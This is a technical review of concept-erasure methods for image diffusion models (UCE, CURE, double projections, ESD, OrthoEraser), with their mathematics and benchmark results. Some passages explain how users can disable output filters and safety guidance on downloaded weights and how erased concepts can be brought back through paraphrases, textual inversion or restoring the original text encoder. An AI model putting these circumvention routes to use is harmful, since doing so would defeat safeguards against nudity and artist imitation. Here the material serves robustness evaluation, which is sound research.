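# Concept unlearning in image generators by projection, fine-tuning, adversarial training and pruning

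## What does it mean to remove a concept from an image model?

Concept erasure, also called concept unlearning, is the editing of a trained image generator so that it no longer produces a chosen concept, which may be an object, a person, an artist's style or a whole kind of content such as nudity. The edit should leave everything else in the model unchanged. For example, a generator that can no longer imitate Van Gogh should still produce cypresses and respond to Monet's name. Research on concept erasure grew quickly in 2023, soon after the release of the Stable Diffusion models, which were capable generators with weights that anyone could download. *A Comprehensive Survey on Concept Erasure in Text-to-Image Diffusion Models* (Kim and Qi, 2025) lists 26 representative methods.

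The target concept is the one a developer wants to remove. The anchor concept is what the edited model produces in its place, usually something broader ("art" for Van Gogh) or whatever an empty prompt would give. The literature does not use these terms consistently. Kim and Qi use "target" for the replacement, and so does *Fantastic Targets for Concept Erasure in Diffusion Models* (2025), which is about how to choose the anchor.

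### How a text-to-image diffusion model works

A diffusion model makes a picture by removing noise in small steps. During training, developers take an image, mix in a known amount of random noise, and train a network to predict the noise they added. That network is the denoiser. In Stable Diffusion it works on a compressed version of the image, called the latent, and a separate decoder turns the finished latent into pixels. *High-Resolution Image Synthesis with Latent Diffusion Models* (2021) introduced this design, with the training objective

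L = E ‖ε − ε_θ(z_t, t, c)‖²

where ε is the added noise, z_t the noisy latent at step t, c the encoded prompt, and ε_θ the denoiser's prediction. To generate, the program starts from pure noise, asks for a prediction, removes part of the predicted noise, and repeats this some tens of times.

What an image model has learned about churches consists of the noise it predicts for a partly denoised image when the prompt mentions a church. Erasing the concept therefore means changing those predictions. No single place in the network stores the concept, and edits in many different places could change the predictions.

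The prompt enters through a text encoder, in Stable Diffusion 1.4 the one from CLIP, a network trained to match images with captions. It turns the prompt into a text embedding, one vector for each token (a word or a piece of one). The denoiser reads the text embedding in its cross-attention layers, which compute

Q = W_Q h,  K = W_K c,  V = W_V c

output = softmax(QKᵀ / √d) V

Here h is the image features at that layer and d is the length of the key vectors. Each position in the picture yields a query, and each token yields a key and a value. At each position, the layer weights the tokens by how well their keys match the query, then sums their values using those weights. Roughly, a token's key determines where it influences the picture, and its value determines what it contributes. The key and value matrices, W_K and W_V, are the only weights in this denoiser that multiply the text embedding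 directly, which is why many erasure methods begin with them.

Much of the drawing happens outside the cross-attention layers. Self-attention layers exchange information between positions in the picture, and feed-forward layers transform the features at each position separately. Neither takes the prompt as an input, but both work on features that already contain information from the prompt, added by cross-attention. Gandikota, Materzyńska and colleagues (2023), in *Erasing Concepts from Diffusion Models*, compared two similar pictures of cars, one of them made from a prompt without the word "car". Cross-attention contributed to the car only when the word was present, while self-attention contributed in both cases. An edit confined to cross-attention can therefore stop the word from affecting the picture without changing the other layers that help draw cars.

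The last ingredient is classifier-free guidance, which Ho and Salimans (2022), in *Classifier-Free Diffusion Guidance*, proposed as a way to trade variety for fidelity. During training they replace the caption with an empty one at random, so that a single network learns to predict noise both with and without a prompt. During generation the program combines the two predictions:

ε̃ = ε_θ(z_t, ∅) + α (ε_θ(z_t, c) − ε_θ(z_t, ∅))

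Here ∅ is the empty prompt, and the guidance scale α is greater than 1. Ho and Salimans write the same formula as (1 + w) times the prediction with the prompt minus w times the prediction without it, so α equals 1 + w. If an edit makes the prediction for "church" identical to the prediction for the empty prompt, the difference in brackets is zero, and the model generates an image as if it had no prompt. If the edit leaves a small difference pointing towards churches, guidance multiplies it by α at every step.

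### From the U-Net to shared attention

Most erasure research has used Stable Diffusion 1.4 or its close relatives. Their denoiser is a U-Net, a network that shrinks the latent through several stages and then enlarges it again, with links between matching stages. According to the textbook *Generative Models* (2026), the step number enters the U-Net through the residual blocks and the text enters through cross-attention.

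Newer generators no longer use this arrangement. Stable Diffusion 3, Flux and Z-Image use transformers and predict a velocity (the direction from noise towards the image) rather than the noise that older models predict. They process text and image tokens together in one joint attention operation. In dual-stream blocks, which Stable Diffusion 3 uses, each type of token has its own query, key and value matrices. In a single-stream model such as Z-Image, both types share them. *Z-Erase* (Jiang, Fan and colleagues, 2026) divides the resulting attention matrix into four blocks: image to image, image to text, text to image, and text to text. The image-to-text block, which pairs image queries with text keys, has the same function as cross-attention in the U-Net but no separate weights of its own.

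Jiang and colleagues applied fine-tuning methods built for Stable Diffusion and Flux directly to Z-Image. Each time, the output collapsed into noise because the edited matrices also process the picture. Their remedy adds a low-rank correction to the shared matrices and applies it only to text tokens. They also tried simply setting the attention from image tokens to the target word to zero, which worked when the word was spelled correctly but failed when it was misspelled.

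*Push-Pull Attentional Anchoring for Diffusion Concept Erasure* (2026) avoids the problem in a different way, by training only the layer through which text enters Z-Image, but it gives only example pictures for that model, with no scores. Keys and values do seem to keep some of their old roles. In Flux's joint attention, *Uni-AdaVD* (2026) found that swapping the values between "cat" and "dog" changed which animal appeared, while swapping the keys changed little.

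The text encoder has changed too. *EraseAnything++* (Fan, Jiang et al., 2026) points out that Flux relies on T5, whose embeddings reflect the sentence as a whole, which makes the usual word-by-word similarity a poor guide to which concepts lie near the target. Because a method's behaviour depends so much on where the model combines text and image, a recovery rate measured on Stable Diffusion 1.4 is weak evidence about the rate on Flux and weaker still about Z-Image.

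### Why edit the weights at all?

A developer could keep unwanted pictures out without editing a trained model, most obviously by filtering the training data. A model never trained on a concept has nothing to recover, which no edit can yet guarantee. The makers of Stable Diffusion 2.0 tried filtering, in a training run that took 150,000 GPU-hours, but it only partly worked. Gandikota and colleagues ran both version 1.4 and version 2.0 on the 4,703 prompts of the I2P benchmark, a collection of real user prompts that tend to elicit inappropriate images. A nudity detector flagged 796 images from version 1.4 and 417 from version 2.0. Users also complained that quality had suffered, although with one training run per version nobody can say how much of that was due to the filtering. Bui (2025) adds in *Erasing Undesirable Concepts in Diffusion Models* that removal requests keep arriving, and a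 developer cannot retrain for each one.

Filters on prompts and outputs are far cheaper, and they make sense for a company that runs its model behind a website, because the company controls the code and can run the checks on every request. Once the weights are public, users can remove those checks. The first Stable Diffusion release came with an output filter, but anyone running the model at home could switch it off because it was a separate piece of code that the generator did not need. Users can also switch off safety guidance, which subtracts an extra term for unsafe content from the noise prediction during generation. *Example-Based Spatial Guidance for Training-Free Concept Erasure in Diffusion Models* (2026) argues that even when safety guidance stays on, weak guidance lets the content through and strong guidance damages harmless parts of the picture.

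When a concept is removed by editing a model's weights, the edit is included in every copy of the edited file. This was the selling point in 2023, when Gandikota and colleagues wrote that their method "cannot be circumvented even if a user has access to model weights". Later tests have contradicted that claim, and much of the interest in the subject is now in how such edits fail and how badly.

It also matters which weights the developer edits. Bui rejects erasing a concept in the text encoder alone, because a user can put the original encoder back, and recommends editing the denoiser instead. Though Bui doesn't take the argument this far, it could also be applied to the whole model. The unedited weights of Stable Diffusion 1.4 are public, so anyone who wants the erased concepts can download the original. Weight edits therefore offer real protection only when a developer makes them before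 the first release, and experiments on Stable Diffusion 1.4 are best read as tests of methods for that case.

### Four families of edits

Projection methods compute new weights directly with linear algebra, without training. They usually replace the key and value matrices so that the target's text embedding produces the keys and values that the anchor's embedding originally produced. Unified Concept Editing (UCE) is the standard example.

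Fine-tuning methods use ordinary training to adjust the denoiser's weights in many small steps until its noise prediction for the target prompt matches a substitute, such as the original model's prediction for the anchor. Erased Stable Diffusion (ESD), by Gandikota and colleagues, is one such method.

In adversarial training, the developer searches for an input that still makes the partly edited model generate the target concept, edits the model to block that input, and then searches again.

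Pruning methods identify the weights or neurons most closely tied to the target and set them to zero. The remaining weights keep their values.

Projection, fine-tuning and pruning are ways of changing a model's weights. Adversarial training concerns which inputs the edit must withstand, so developers can combine it with any of the other three. RECE, for instance, alternates between searching for inputs that revive the target concept and making projection-style updates. *Empty SPACE* (2026) also mixes categories, using a closed-form calculation to produce a sparse matrix that resembles the result of pruning. Comparing "projection" with "adversarial training" can therefore mislead, because the methods under those labels may differ both in how they change the weights and in which inputs they must withstand. Comparing UCE with RECE is a fairer test of what the adversarial part adds, since both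 edit the cross-attention matrices in closed form.

Kim and Qi divide the field into fine-tuning, closed-form editing and inference-time intervention. Their closed-form group largely corresponds to projection. They have no separate category for adversarial training and instead group those methods by how the weights change, with AdvUnlearn, Receler and R.A.C.E. under fine-tuning and RECE under closed-form editing. This scheme is arguably tidier, but it hides whether a method uses adversarial training, which matters most when someone tries to bring a concept back. Pruning has no category either; the nearest entry is SalUn, which selects influential weights and then fine-tunes them. Inference-time methods don't change the weights, so there is no weight edit to reverse.

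Fan and colleagues list adversarial training as a separate category, alongside fine-tuning and closed-form solutions. Their example, a method called EAP, shows how loosely people use the word "adversarial". As Bui explains it, EAP's inner search finds the harmless concept that the edit would damage most, so that training can protect it. This search is adversarial in form, but it does not make the model more resistant to inputs that bring back the removed concept.

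### How researchers measure erasure

The most common measure is classifier accuracy on the erased concept. Researchers generate pictures from prompts that name the concept, run an image classifier on them, and count how often it detects the concept. They need to compare the result with the unedited model's, because classifiers can miss a concept that is present. In Bui's tests on ten easily recognised object classes, a standard classifier failed to find the named object in 22% of the unedited model's pictures, so a "recovered" accuracy of 70% is close to full recovery.

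ESR (erasure or erasing success rate) has opposite meanings in Kim and Qi's survey and in Bui's tables. The survey's formula gives the share of images that still show the target, so lower is better, while Bui's tables give the share that do not, so higher is better. For nudity, researchers use a detector with an adjustable threshold, which can change the result a great deal. In Bui's tables, the same fine-tuned model has 13.84% of its images flagged at a threshold of 0.3 and 1.68% at 0.8.

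CLIP similarity is a softer measure than classifier accuracy. It scores how well a picture matches the concept's name and can register traces that a classifier misses, so the two measures can disagree. *When Are Concepts Erased From Diffusion Models?* (Lu, Kriplani and colleagues, 2025) tested seven edits of Stable Diffusion 1.4 on ten objects and three art styles. With ordinary prompts, gradient ascent, which trains the model to make the target less likely, gave a classifier accuracy of 0.6% and a CLIP score of 24.3. UCE gave 4.4% and 22.4. Lower values indicate more thorough erasure on both measures, so gradient ascent did better on classifier accuracy and UCE did better on CLIP score.

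Evaluations also check whether the rest of the model still works, usually by measuring classifier accuracy on unrelated concepts, where higher is better. They often add the Fréchet Inception Distance, which compares the overall statistics of two sets of images. Bui found that erasing "garbage truck" also affected "bus", and that erasure harms related concepts more than distant ones, so a test set of distant concepts will miss most of the harm and can make a method look better than it is.

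### What it takes to bring a concept back

None of these measures shows whether the concept is gone. Lu and colleagues observe that a diffusion model given a string of random letters still produces a coherent picture. So when an edited model is given "a photo of a church" and produces a coherent picture of something else, it may have lost the ability to draw churches, which they call destruction-based removal, or only the link between the word and that ability, which they call guidance-based avoidance. They suggest telling the two apart by trying to bring the concept back.

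An edit is more reversible, in this sense, the less access, data and computation someone needs to make the model produce the target again. A new text input requires the least access. It can be a paraphrase, a prompt found by automated search, or a learned vector used in place of a word's embedding, though the vector requires running the model oneself. Visual context requires somewhat more. Lu and colleagues gave edited models either a picture of the target with a region masked out or an image that the unedited model had left unfinished after 5 or 10 of 50 steps, and checked how the edited models completed it. Someone with the weights can also alter the internal activations, the values that the network computes while it generates. Lu and colleagues tested a mild version of this by adding extra noise to the latent after each step. None of these methods changes the model's weights.

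Other routes to recovering a concept change the model's weights. Further training may bring the concept back, intentionally or by accident. Researchers call this resurgence when the training data does not contain the concept. Direct repair alters or replaces the edited weights without training, most simply by restoring the original text encoder. An edit that resists a strong route may still fail against a weaker one, because each route exploits something different that the edit may have left in place.

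Tests that supply pictures of the target are also hard to interpret, because generators can learn new subjects from a handful of images. If an edited model draws churches again after training on pictures of churches, it may have recovered what it kept, or it may have relearned the concept from the examples. Only recovery shows that the erasure was shallow. Telling the two apart requires a control, ideally a model that never had the concept and gets the same pictures and the same amount of training. If the edited model learns to draw churches much faster than the control, some of the concept had survived the edit.

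Textual inversion is a borderline case. It keeps the weights fixed and searches for a single vector that makes the model reproduce a few supplied images. Lu and colleagues used it to raise classifier accuracy on the erased concept from 4.4% to 71.2% for UCE, but accuracy stayed at 0.6% for the model edited by gradient ascent. The vector alone evidently cannot supply the concept, or it would have worked on both models, so most of what returned under UCE must already have been in the weights. The comparison is imperfect, though, because the gradient-ascent model also scored only 52.2% on unrelated concepts, against 75.0% for UCE. A model damaged that widely might fail to draw the erased concept from any vector, whether or not it had lost that concept in particular.

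## What does a projection method change?

Textual inversion recovers a great deal from a model edited with UCE, probably partly because UCE edits so little of the model. UCE replaces only the key and value matrices, which *CURE* (Das Biswas, Roy and Roy, 2025) puts at 2.23% of Stable Diffusion 1.4.

"Projection" has two meanings here. In neural networks, a projection matrix is any matrix that turns one vector into another, such as the matrices that turn a text embedding into keys and values. UCE is a projection method only because it edits those matrices. In linear algebra, an orthogonal projector is a matrix that removes the part of a vector lying along certain directions and keeps the rest. CURE multiplies the key and value matrices by a matrix close to an orthogonal projector. Other methods use projectors to prevent the edit from affecting concepts the model should retain.

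### How UCE computes a new matrix

Gandikota, Orgad and colleagues (2023), in *Unified Concept Editing in Diffusion Models*, start from two lists of text embeddings. List E holds the target embeddings c_i, each with an anchor embedding c_i*. List P holds the embeddings c_j that the edit should preserve. For each old key or value matrix W_old, they look for a new matrix W that gives each target the output that W_old gave its anchor, and gives each preserved embedding the same output as before. Usually no matrix does both perfectly, so they minimise the total squared error:

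Σ_E ‖W c_i − W_old c_i*‖² + Σ_P ‖W c_j − W_old c_j‖² + λ ‖W − W_old‖²

The last term is a penalty on the size of the change, summed over all the entries of the matrix. The whole expression is quadratic in W, so it has a minimum where its derivative is zero. Collecting the terms that contain W gives

W (Σ_E c_i c_iᵀ + Σ_P c_j c_jᵀ + λI) = W_old (Σ_E c_i* c_iᵀ + Σ_P c_j c_jᵀ + λI)

If B is the bracket on the left and A the bracket on the right, the solution is

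W = W_old A B⁻¹

People call UCE a closed-form method because a formula like this gives the answer in one step.

A and B contain only text embeddings, so with a single λ, the factor A B⁻¹ is the same for every key and value matrix in the network. The edited model therefore behaves exactly like the original model with its text embeddings multiplied by A B⁻¹ just before cross-attention. UCE changes how the prompt enters the denoiser, but not what the denoiser can do with a given input.

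Gandikota and colleagues use a broader word as the anchor for an artist's style and the empty prompt for nudity. *Holistic Unlearning Benchmark* (2024) uses the empty prompt for objects too. When a name has several tokens, UCE matches the last token of the target to the last token of the anchor.

UCE's main addition was P, the list of embeddings to preserve. An earlier method, TIME, had the penalty but no such list. The penalty limited changes to the matrix equally in all directions, so an edit meant to make the model generate more female doctors could also change its images of teachers.

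### A two-dimensional example

Real text embeddings in Stable Diffusion 1.4 have 768 dimensions, but two are enough to see what the formula does. Let the old matrix be the identity, so that every embedding is its own output. The target is (1, 0). The embedding (0, 1) serves both as the anchor and as the one preserved embedding. With λ = 0.1, the two brackets are

A = [0.1, 0; 1, 1.1]  B = [1.1, 0; 0, 1.1]

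where a semicolon separates the rows. Dividing A by 1.1 gives the new matrix:

W = [0.09, 0; 0.91, 1]

The preserved embedding (0, 1) still produces (0, 1). The target now produces (0.09, 0.91), which is nearly the anchor's output but retains 9% of the target's original output. Without the penalty, the new matrix is [0, 0; 1, 1], and the target produces exactly (0, 1).

The leftover 9% comes from the penalty alone. When the target is at right angles to everything on the preserved list, the fraction that remains is λ / (‖c‖² + λ). This fraction depends only on the size of λ relative to the squared length of the embedding, so less of the target remains when embeddings are longer. With λ = 1 and the same short vectors, half of the target's output would remain.

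Without the penalty, the formula can fail, even though leaving it out looks better in the two-dimensional example. If the example had a third dimension, no embedding on either list would point along the new axis, so B would have a zero there and no inverse. The same happens in 768 dimensions whenever the lists hold fewer than 768 independent embeddings. The main text of the UCE paper prints the objective without a penalty, but Gandikota and colleagues make B invertible by adding to list P one extra vector along each coordinate axis. The outer products of those vectors sum to the identity matrix, so adding them is equivalent to a penalty with λ = 1, and scaling the vectors gives any other λ. *Empty SPACE* writes UCE with an explicit penalty. Vision Unlearning's module *vision_unlearning.unlearner.uce_sd_erase*, adapted from UCE's released code, has a setting for it called "lamb", next to separate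 weights for erasing and preserving. People therefore use the penalised form in practice, though the 0.1 in this example is only an illustration. The penalty also keeps the example's matrix invertible, which affects how easily someone could undo the edit.

UCE moves an embedding only to the extent that it overlaps with the embeddings on list E. With the penalty in place, an embedding on the third axis, (0, 0, 1), therefore passes through unchanged, even if it belongs to a phrase that evokes the target without naming it. *Concept Unlearning via Cross-Attention Activation Projection for Diffusion Models* (2026) makes this its main objection to closed-form methods, which represent the target through a few short prompts and so miss paraphrases. It proposes describing the target by the activations that the prompt causes in cross-attention.

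### Deleting directions with an orthogonal projector

UCE sends the target somewhere else, whereas an orthogonal projector removes it and puts nothing in its place. Suppose the columns of a matrix U are perpendicular to one another and each has length 1. For any embedding x, the vector Uᵀx lists how far x extends along each column, and UUᵀx adds those pieces back together. UUᵀx is therefore the part of x that lies in the subspace spanned by the columns. Subtracting it leaves

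x − UUᵀx = (I − UUᵀ) x

which is the part of x outside the subspace. Applying I − UUᵀ a second time changes nothing, because UᵀU = I and there is nothing left to remove.

For the target (1, 0) in the example, I − UUᵀ is [0, 0; 0, 1]. This projector turns the target into the zero vector and leaves (0, 1) unchanged. In cross-attention, a token with a zero value vector adds nothing to the picture, although it can still take some attention weight from the other tokens. The projector turns the mixed embedding (1, 1) into (0, 1), while UCE without the penalty turns it into (0, 2) because it converts the target part into more of the anchor.

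A concept rarely corresponds to a single embedding, so CURE has to find a subspace. Das Biswas and colleagues collect the token embeddings of prompts about the target as the columns of a matrix and apply singular value decomposition, which factors the matrix as UΣVᵀ. The columns of U are perpendicular directions in embedding space. The diagonal entries of Σ, the singular values, measure how much of the collected embeddings lies along each direction. Directions with large singular values are common to the target's prompts, while those with small values often reflect incidental wording.

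Plain UUᵀ treats all these directions alike. CURE weights them instead. If r is a direction's share of the total squared singular values, its weight is

f(r) = αr / ((α − 1) r + 1)

With α = 1, the weight is r. As α grows, every weight approaches 1 and the matrix approaches a true projector. Das Biswas and colleagues used α = 2 for styles and objects, and α = 5 for nudity. At α = 2, a direction that accounts for half of the total has a weight of 0.67, so embeddings keep a third of their length along it. They keep 82% along a direction that accounts for a tenth. At α = 5, they keep 17% and 64%, respectively. As tested, CURE therefore weakens most of the target's directions, though it is described as orthogonal projection. It completely deletes a direction only when that direction accounts for the whole total.

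CURE also builds a second weighted matrix from concepts to retain. If P_f comes from the target and P_r from the retained concepts, the edit is

W_new = W_old (I − P_f + P_f P_r)

The last term puts back what the two have in common. For example, "nude anime" overlaps with "anime", which the developer may want to keep. If P_f and P_r were true projectors, any embedding inside the retained subspace would stay the same, because P_r would not change it and the two P_f terms would cancel. With CURE's softer weights, this is only approximately true. Das Biswas and colleagues used no retained concepts when they erased nudity and objects.

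CURE, like UCE, multiplies the old matrix by one factor computed from text embeddings. Both edits are therefore equivalent to changing the embedding before it reaches an unedited network.

### What the second projection protects

UCE's least-squares fit can change the outputs of concepts on its preserved list in exchange for moving the target closer to its anchor. Suppose the preserved embedding in the example is (0.8, 0.6) instead of (0, 1), so that it overlaps with the target, while the anchor stays at (0, 1) and the penalty at 0.1. UCE now moves the target's output 81% of the way to the anchor's. It also shifts the preserved output in the same direction, by 14% of the distance between target and anchor. *Closed-Form Concept Erasure via Double Projections* (Zhang, Cheng and colleagues, CVPR 2026) proves that when a preserved embedding overlaps enough with the target, the fit must disturb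 it by at least a fixed fraction of what it does to the target.

The method has two steps, and the first picks the anchor. A developer names several safe concepts, and the method uses the point in their span closest to the target. This keeps whatever the target shares with the safe concepts and makes the edit smaller. A developer can also skip this step and choose a fixed anchor, as in UCE.

The second projection protects the preserved embeddings, and it does so exactly. Zhang and colleagues write the new matrix as W_old + ΔW and require ΔW to give zero for every preserved embedding. Let N be the orthogonal projector that deletes everything in the span of the preserved embeddings. For a target c with anchor c*, the smallest change that meets the requirement and completely erases the target is

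ΔW = W_old (c* − c)(Nc)ᵀ / ‖Nc‖²

Multiplying ΔW by c gives W_old (c* − c), the change needed to replace the target's output with the anchor's. Multiplying it by a preserved embedding p gives zero, because Np is zero. In the overlapping example, the target moves all the way to (0, 1) and (0.8, 0.6) does not move.

The guarantee covers only the listed embeddings and their combinations. In the example, the anchor is not on the list, and its output moves to (1.33, −0.33), closer to the target's old output than to its own old output. Two dimensions are too few to protect the anchor as well, but 768 are enough. When the target resembles the protected concepts, Nc is short, and dividing by its squared length makes the change large, so other embeddings move further. If the target lies entirely within the span of the preserved embeddings, Nc is zero and no edit of this kind can erase it. For long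 lists, Zhang and colleagues therefore use singular value decomposition to protect only the strongest directions, and prove a bound on how far the preserved embeddings can then move.

In Zhang and colleagues' tests on Stable Diffusion 1.4, accuracy on the other objects fell by an average of 2.4 percentage points even with exact protection, compared with 6.7 points for UCE. They attribute the remaining loss to the text encoder. The edit protects a concept's embedding as it appears on the list, but position in the prompt and the surrounding words change that embedding before it reaches cross-attention.

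Several other methods use the same idea. SPEED, as described in *Empty SPACE*, limits interference by confining its edit to a null space (the set of directions that protected embeddings do not use). *HOSE* (2026) keeps its changes perpendicular to features of general knowledge and limits the size of those changes separately in each layer of the U-Net. *Orthogonal Concept Erasure for Diffusion Models* (ICML 2026) argues against adding any ΔW to the weights. It claims that a concept's meaning depends mainly on the direction of a neuron's weights, and that general ability depends on the angles between neurons, which an additive change can disturb.

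OrthoEraser applies a projector to activations while the model generates and edits no weights. Shi, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *OrthoEraser*, first train a sparse autoencoder, a network that rewrites a layer's activations as a sum of a few directions from a large dictionary. They find the dictionary entries that respond most to unsafe prompts, switch them off, and see which harmless entries change as a result. These harmless entries are the ones to protect. If the columns of Q are perpendicular unit vectors spanning their directions, and d is the combined unsafe direction, the method subtracts from the activations a multiple of

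(I − QQᵀ) d

In this formula, the projector acts on the edit, removing from d whatever overlaps with the protected features so that the subtraction cannot change them. CURE instead uses its projector to remove the target from the embedding. Shi and colleagues appear to intervene inside the text encoder, since their layer has a width of 768 and they choose it by attention between words. Users can switch this step off, as they can safety guidance.

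### Speed, scale and erasure

Closed-form edits take seconds. Das Biswas and colleagues measured the time needed to remove nudity on an A40 graphics card: about 1 second for UCE, 2 for CURE and 3 for RECE, the adversarial extension of UCE. ESD took about 4,500 seconds. On an older RTX 3090, Zhang and colleagues measured 7.2 seconds for UCE and 7.4 for double projections, against 11.2 minutes for ESD.

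The number of concepts is a more serious limit than time. Gandikota and colleagues used UCE to erase some of 1,000 artists and put the rest on the preserved list. After 100 erasures, the CLIP score on ordinary captions was 30.08, close to the unedited model's 31.32. After 500, it was 21.06, and the Fréchet Inception Distance had risen from about 15 to 72. They suggest that a model must retain some minimum number of artists to keep working. Another possible explanation is that a linear map on 768 dimensions cannot satisfy 1,000 independent constraints, and the conflicts increase as more artists move from the preserved list to the erased one. Das Biswas and colleagues found a similar limit when they tried erasing up to 1,000 artists with CURE, which interfered with other art beyond about 100.

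Methods that add training can handle more concepts. Kim and Qi report that MACE handles up to 100 concepts and EMCID more than 1,000 simultaneous edits. According to *Concept Removal for Frontier Image Generative Models* (2026), MACE trains a small LoRA adapter for each concept and merges the adapters in closed form. EMCID combines closed-form updates with self-distillation, in which a model learns from its own outputs.

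The erasure is usually thorough on prompts that name the erased concept. The table gives the percentage of pictures in which an automatic classifier still found that concept, averaged over the concepts in each test.

| Test | Unedited model | UCE | Newer method |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ten objects, Stable Diffusion 1.4 (Das Biswas and colleagues) | 78.2 | 2.6 | CURE: 1.3 |
| Same objects, similar classes merged (Zhang and colleagues) | 85.9 | 7.8 | Double projections: 0.8 |
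| Five artists' styles, Stable Diffusion 1.4 (Zhang and colleagues) | 79.5 | 14.5 | Double projections: 11.7 |
| Ten objects, Flux (Zhang and colleagues) | 90.6 | 23.9 | Double projections: 1.0 |

The lead over UCE on Stable Diffusion 1.4 is less certain than the averages suggest. In tests by Zhang and colleagues, UCE left golf balls in 56% of pictures, and its average without golf balls would be 2.4%. The original UCE paper reported 0.8% for golf balls. The two tests used different scoring, but a gap that wide means that how someone runs UCE can matter more than the choice between UCE and a newer method.

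Removal of a style is harder to judge. When Das Biswas and colleagues used GPT-4o to identify the artist, it named Van Gogh for 95% of pictures after UCE, the same as for the unedited model, and for 30% after CURE. Zhang and colleagues used CLIP and found that UCE cut recognition of Van Gogh from 63% to 7%. Either the UCE edits in the two studies differed a great deal or GPT-4o and CLIP measured different things.

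To test nudity removal, Das Biswas and colleagues ran the I2P prompts and counted exposed body parts with a detector. They found 646 for the unedited model, 126 for UCE and 11 for CURE. Shi and colleagues report 5 for OrthoEraser. Their table has the same 646 for the unedited model, but 186 for UCE and 121 for ESD, where the CURE paper has 126 and 59. The difference between 11 and 5 is therefore weak evidence that OrthoEraser removes more nudity than CURE. OrthoEraser's count also depends on the choice of layer, rising to 17 at a neighbouring layer and 24 at an early one.

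Shi and colleagues also claim a large advantage in image quality, with a Fréchet Inception Distance of 1.15 against 16.64 for the next best method. They measure OrthoEraser's distance from the unedited model's images, but the other scores in their table look more like distances from real photographs. For example, they list ESD at 16.88, while the UCE paper measured one version of ESD at 3.73 from the unedited model's images and 14.16 from real ones. If the other scores are distances from real photographs, most of the advantage comes from comparing two different quantities.

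Closed-form edits are less effective on Stable Diffusion XL, a larger model that still uses cross-attention. In the *Empty SPACE* tests, a CLIP classifier still found Van Gogh's style in 86% of pictures after UCE and 92% after SPEED, compared with 100% before. SPEED left other artists almost untouched, as expected of an edit that changes so little. The paper's own method, SPACE, lowered the figure for Van Gogh to 72% but also cut recognition of Picasso's style, which it was supposed to preserve, from 100% to 58%.

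*Empty SPACE* attributes the weakness to the size of the key and value matrices, which grow from 19 million weights in Stable Diffusion 1.5 to 340 million in Stable Diffusion XL. This is doubtful as a full explanation, because in UCE's formula the factor A B⁻¹ acts on the text embedding before the old matrix does, so the target gets nearly the anchor's keys and values however large that matrix is. Stable Diffusion XL also passes a summary of the whole prompt to the denoiser outside cross-attention, where edits to the key and value matrices have no effect. This could account for some of the weakness, though none of these tests isolates its effect.

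### When text and image share attention

UCE requires a matrix that multiplies only a fixed text embedding. *Concept Removal for Frontier Image Generative Models* describes it as applicable to any architecture with linear cross-attention projections. Joint attention does not meet this requirement, most clearly in Z-Image, where text and image share the matrices. Even in dual-stream blocks, the text vectors carry information from the image after the first block and change from one generation step to the next, so there is no single embedding c to put into the formula.

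Zhang and colleagues get around this on Flux by applying the closed-form update to the embedding layers, before text and image meet. The edit then acts on words before position and context have altered them, which removes the source of error they had found in Stable Diffusion. Double projections brought recognition of the erased objects down to 1.0%, with a loss of 0.6 points on the others. UCE, applied in the same place, erased several objects completely but left gas pumps in 73% of pictures and golf balls in 76%. It cost the other objects 2.2 points. (The paper's text gives that loss as 23.9%, which is actually UCE's average on the erased objects.)

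Zhang and colleagues describe the edited layers as part of the text encoders, so moving the edit there exposes it to Bui's objection that a user can put the original encoder back. These scores do not measure that weakness.

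## What does fine-tuning change?

Fine-tuning trains the denoiser toward a target noise prediction and can change weights anywhere in the denoiser. The developer therefore has to choose both the target and which layers to train. A projection method changes the noise prediction indirectly, by setting the keys and values that a prompt produces.

### How ESD builds its training target

Erased Stable Diffusion (ESD) needs the concept's name and no pictures. Gandikota and colleagues begin with the probability that the edited model should give to an image x:

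P_new(x) ∝ P_old(x) / P_old(c | x)^η

Here P_old(c | x) is the probability, according to the original model, that x shows the concept c, and η is the strength of the edit. The more an image looks like the concept, the more this division lowers its probability relative to other images. By Bayes' rule, P_old(c | x) is proportional to P_old(x | c) / P_old(x), so taking logarithms and then gradients gives

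∇ log P_new(x) = ∇ log P_old(x) − η (∇ log P_old(x | c) − ∇ log P_old(x))

A denoiser's noise prediction is proportional to such a gradient, with the same factor for every term at a given noise level. Replacing each gradient with the matching prediction gives the training target:

ε_target = ε\*(z_t, ∅) − η (ε\*(z_t, c) − ε\*(z_t, ∅))

where ε\* is a frozen copy of the original model. This is the formula for classifier-free guidance with a negative guidance scale.

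At each training step, the edited model partially generates an image from the prompt c. A frozen copy of the original model then predicts the noise in that latent twice, with the prompt and without it, and the two predictions determine the target. The loss is the squared distance between the target and the edited model's prediction for c. Gandikota and colleagues ran 1,000 such steps with one latent at a time. *CRCE* (2025) classes the procedure as self-distillation because the only teacher is the original model.

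Suppose that, for one value in the latent, the frozen copy predicts 0.2 with the empty prompt and 0.8 with the prompt "church". The difference is 0.6, so with η = 1 the training target is 0.2 − 0.6 = −0.4. At a guidance scale of 7.5, the original model's guided prediction is 0.2 + 7.5 × 0.6 = 4.7. If the edited model reaches its target and still predicts 0.2 for the empty prompt, its guided prediction is 0.2 + 7.5 × (−0.6) = −4.3, so the prompt "church" now pushes the image away from churches as strongly as it used to push towards them.

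ESD reverses the prompt's steering. It does not directly train away the ability to draw a church, because the loss covers only what the model predicts when the prompt is "church". The target seems to require some of that ability. It contains the original difference of 0.6 with its sign changed, and this difference varies with the latent and the step, so a network that had lost all information about what churches look like could not reproduce it. The model being trained also generates the training latents, so they presumably show less of a church as the edit takes hold, and later updates do little to change how the network handles a half-finished image of a church.

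The loss also has no term for other concepts, which *CRCE* describes as ESD's main limitation. A higher η therefore damages those concepts more. With η = 3, the training target in the example is −1.6 and the guided prediction is −13.3. When Gandikota and colleagues erased nudity, η = 1 removed 83% of cases and cut classification accuracy on ordinary objects by 7%. With η = 3, the method removed 88% of cases and cut accuracy by 14%, and with η = 10 it removed 92% and cut accuracy by 34%.

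### Which layers ESD trains

ESD-x trains only the denoiser's cross-attention layers. Gandikota and colleagues designed it for concepts that people ask for by name, especially artists' styles. ESD-u trains all the denoiser's other layers. They designed it for nudity and whole classes of object, which can appear in an image even when the prompt does not mention them.

ESD-u and ESD-x use the same loss, which always includes the target's name, so ESD-u affects more prompts only because it trains different layers. Those layers process image features, and similar features appear under many prompts. Removing Van Gogh's brushwork for prompts that contain "Van Gogh" therefore also affects similar brushwork for prompts that name other painters. In Gandikota and colleagues' images, ESD-u removed aspects of Van Gogh's style from other artists' work, while ESD-x left other styles nearly unchanged.

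ESD-x edits the same layers as UCE, but it can change each layer differently and can also change the query matrices, which act on the picture. Its effect therefore need not be equivalent to a single change to the prompt's embedding, whereas the effect of UCE's edit is.

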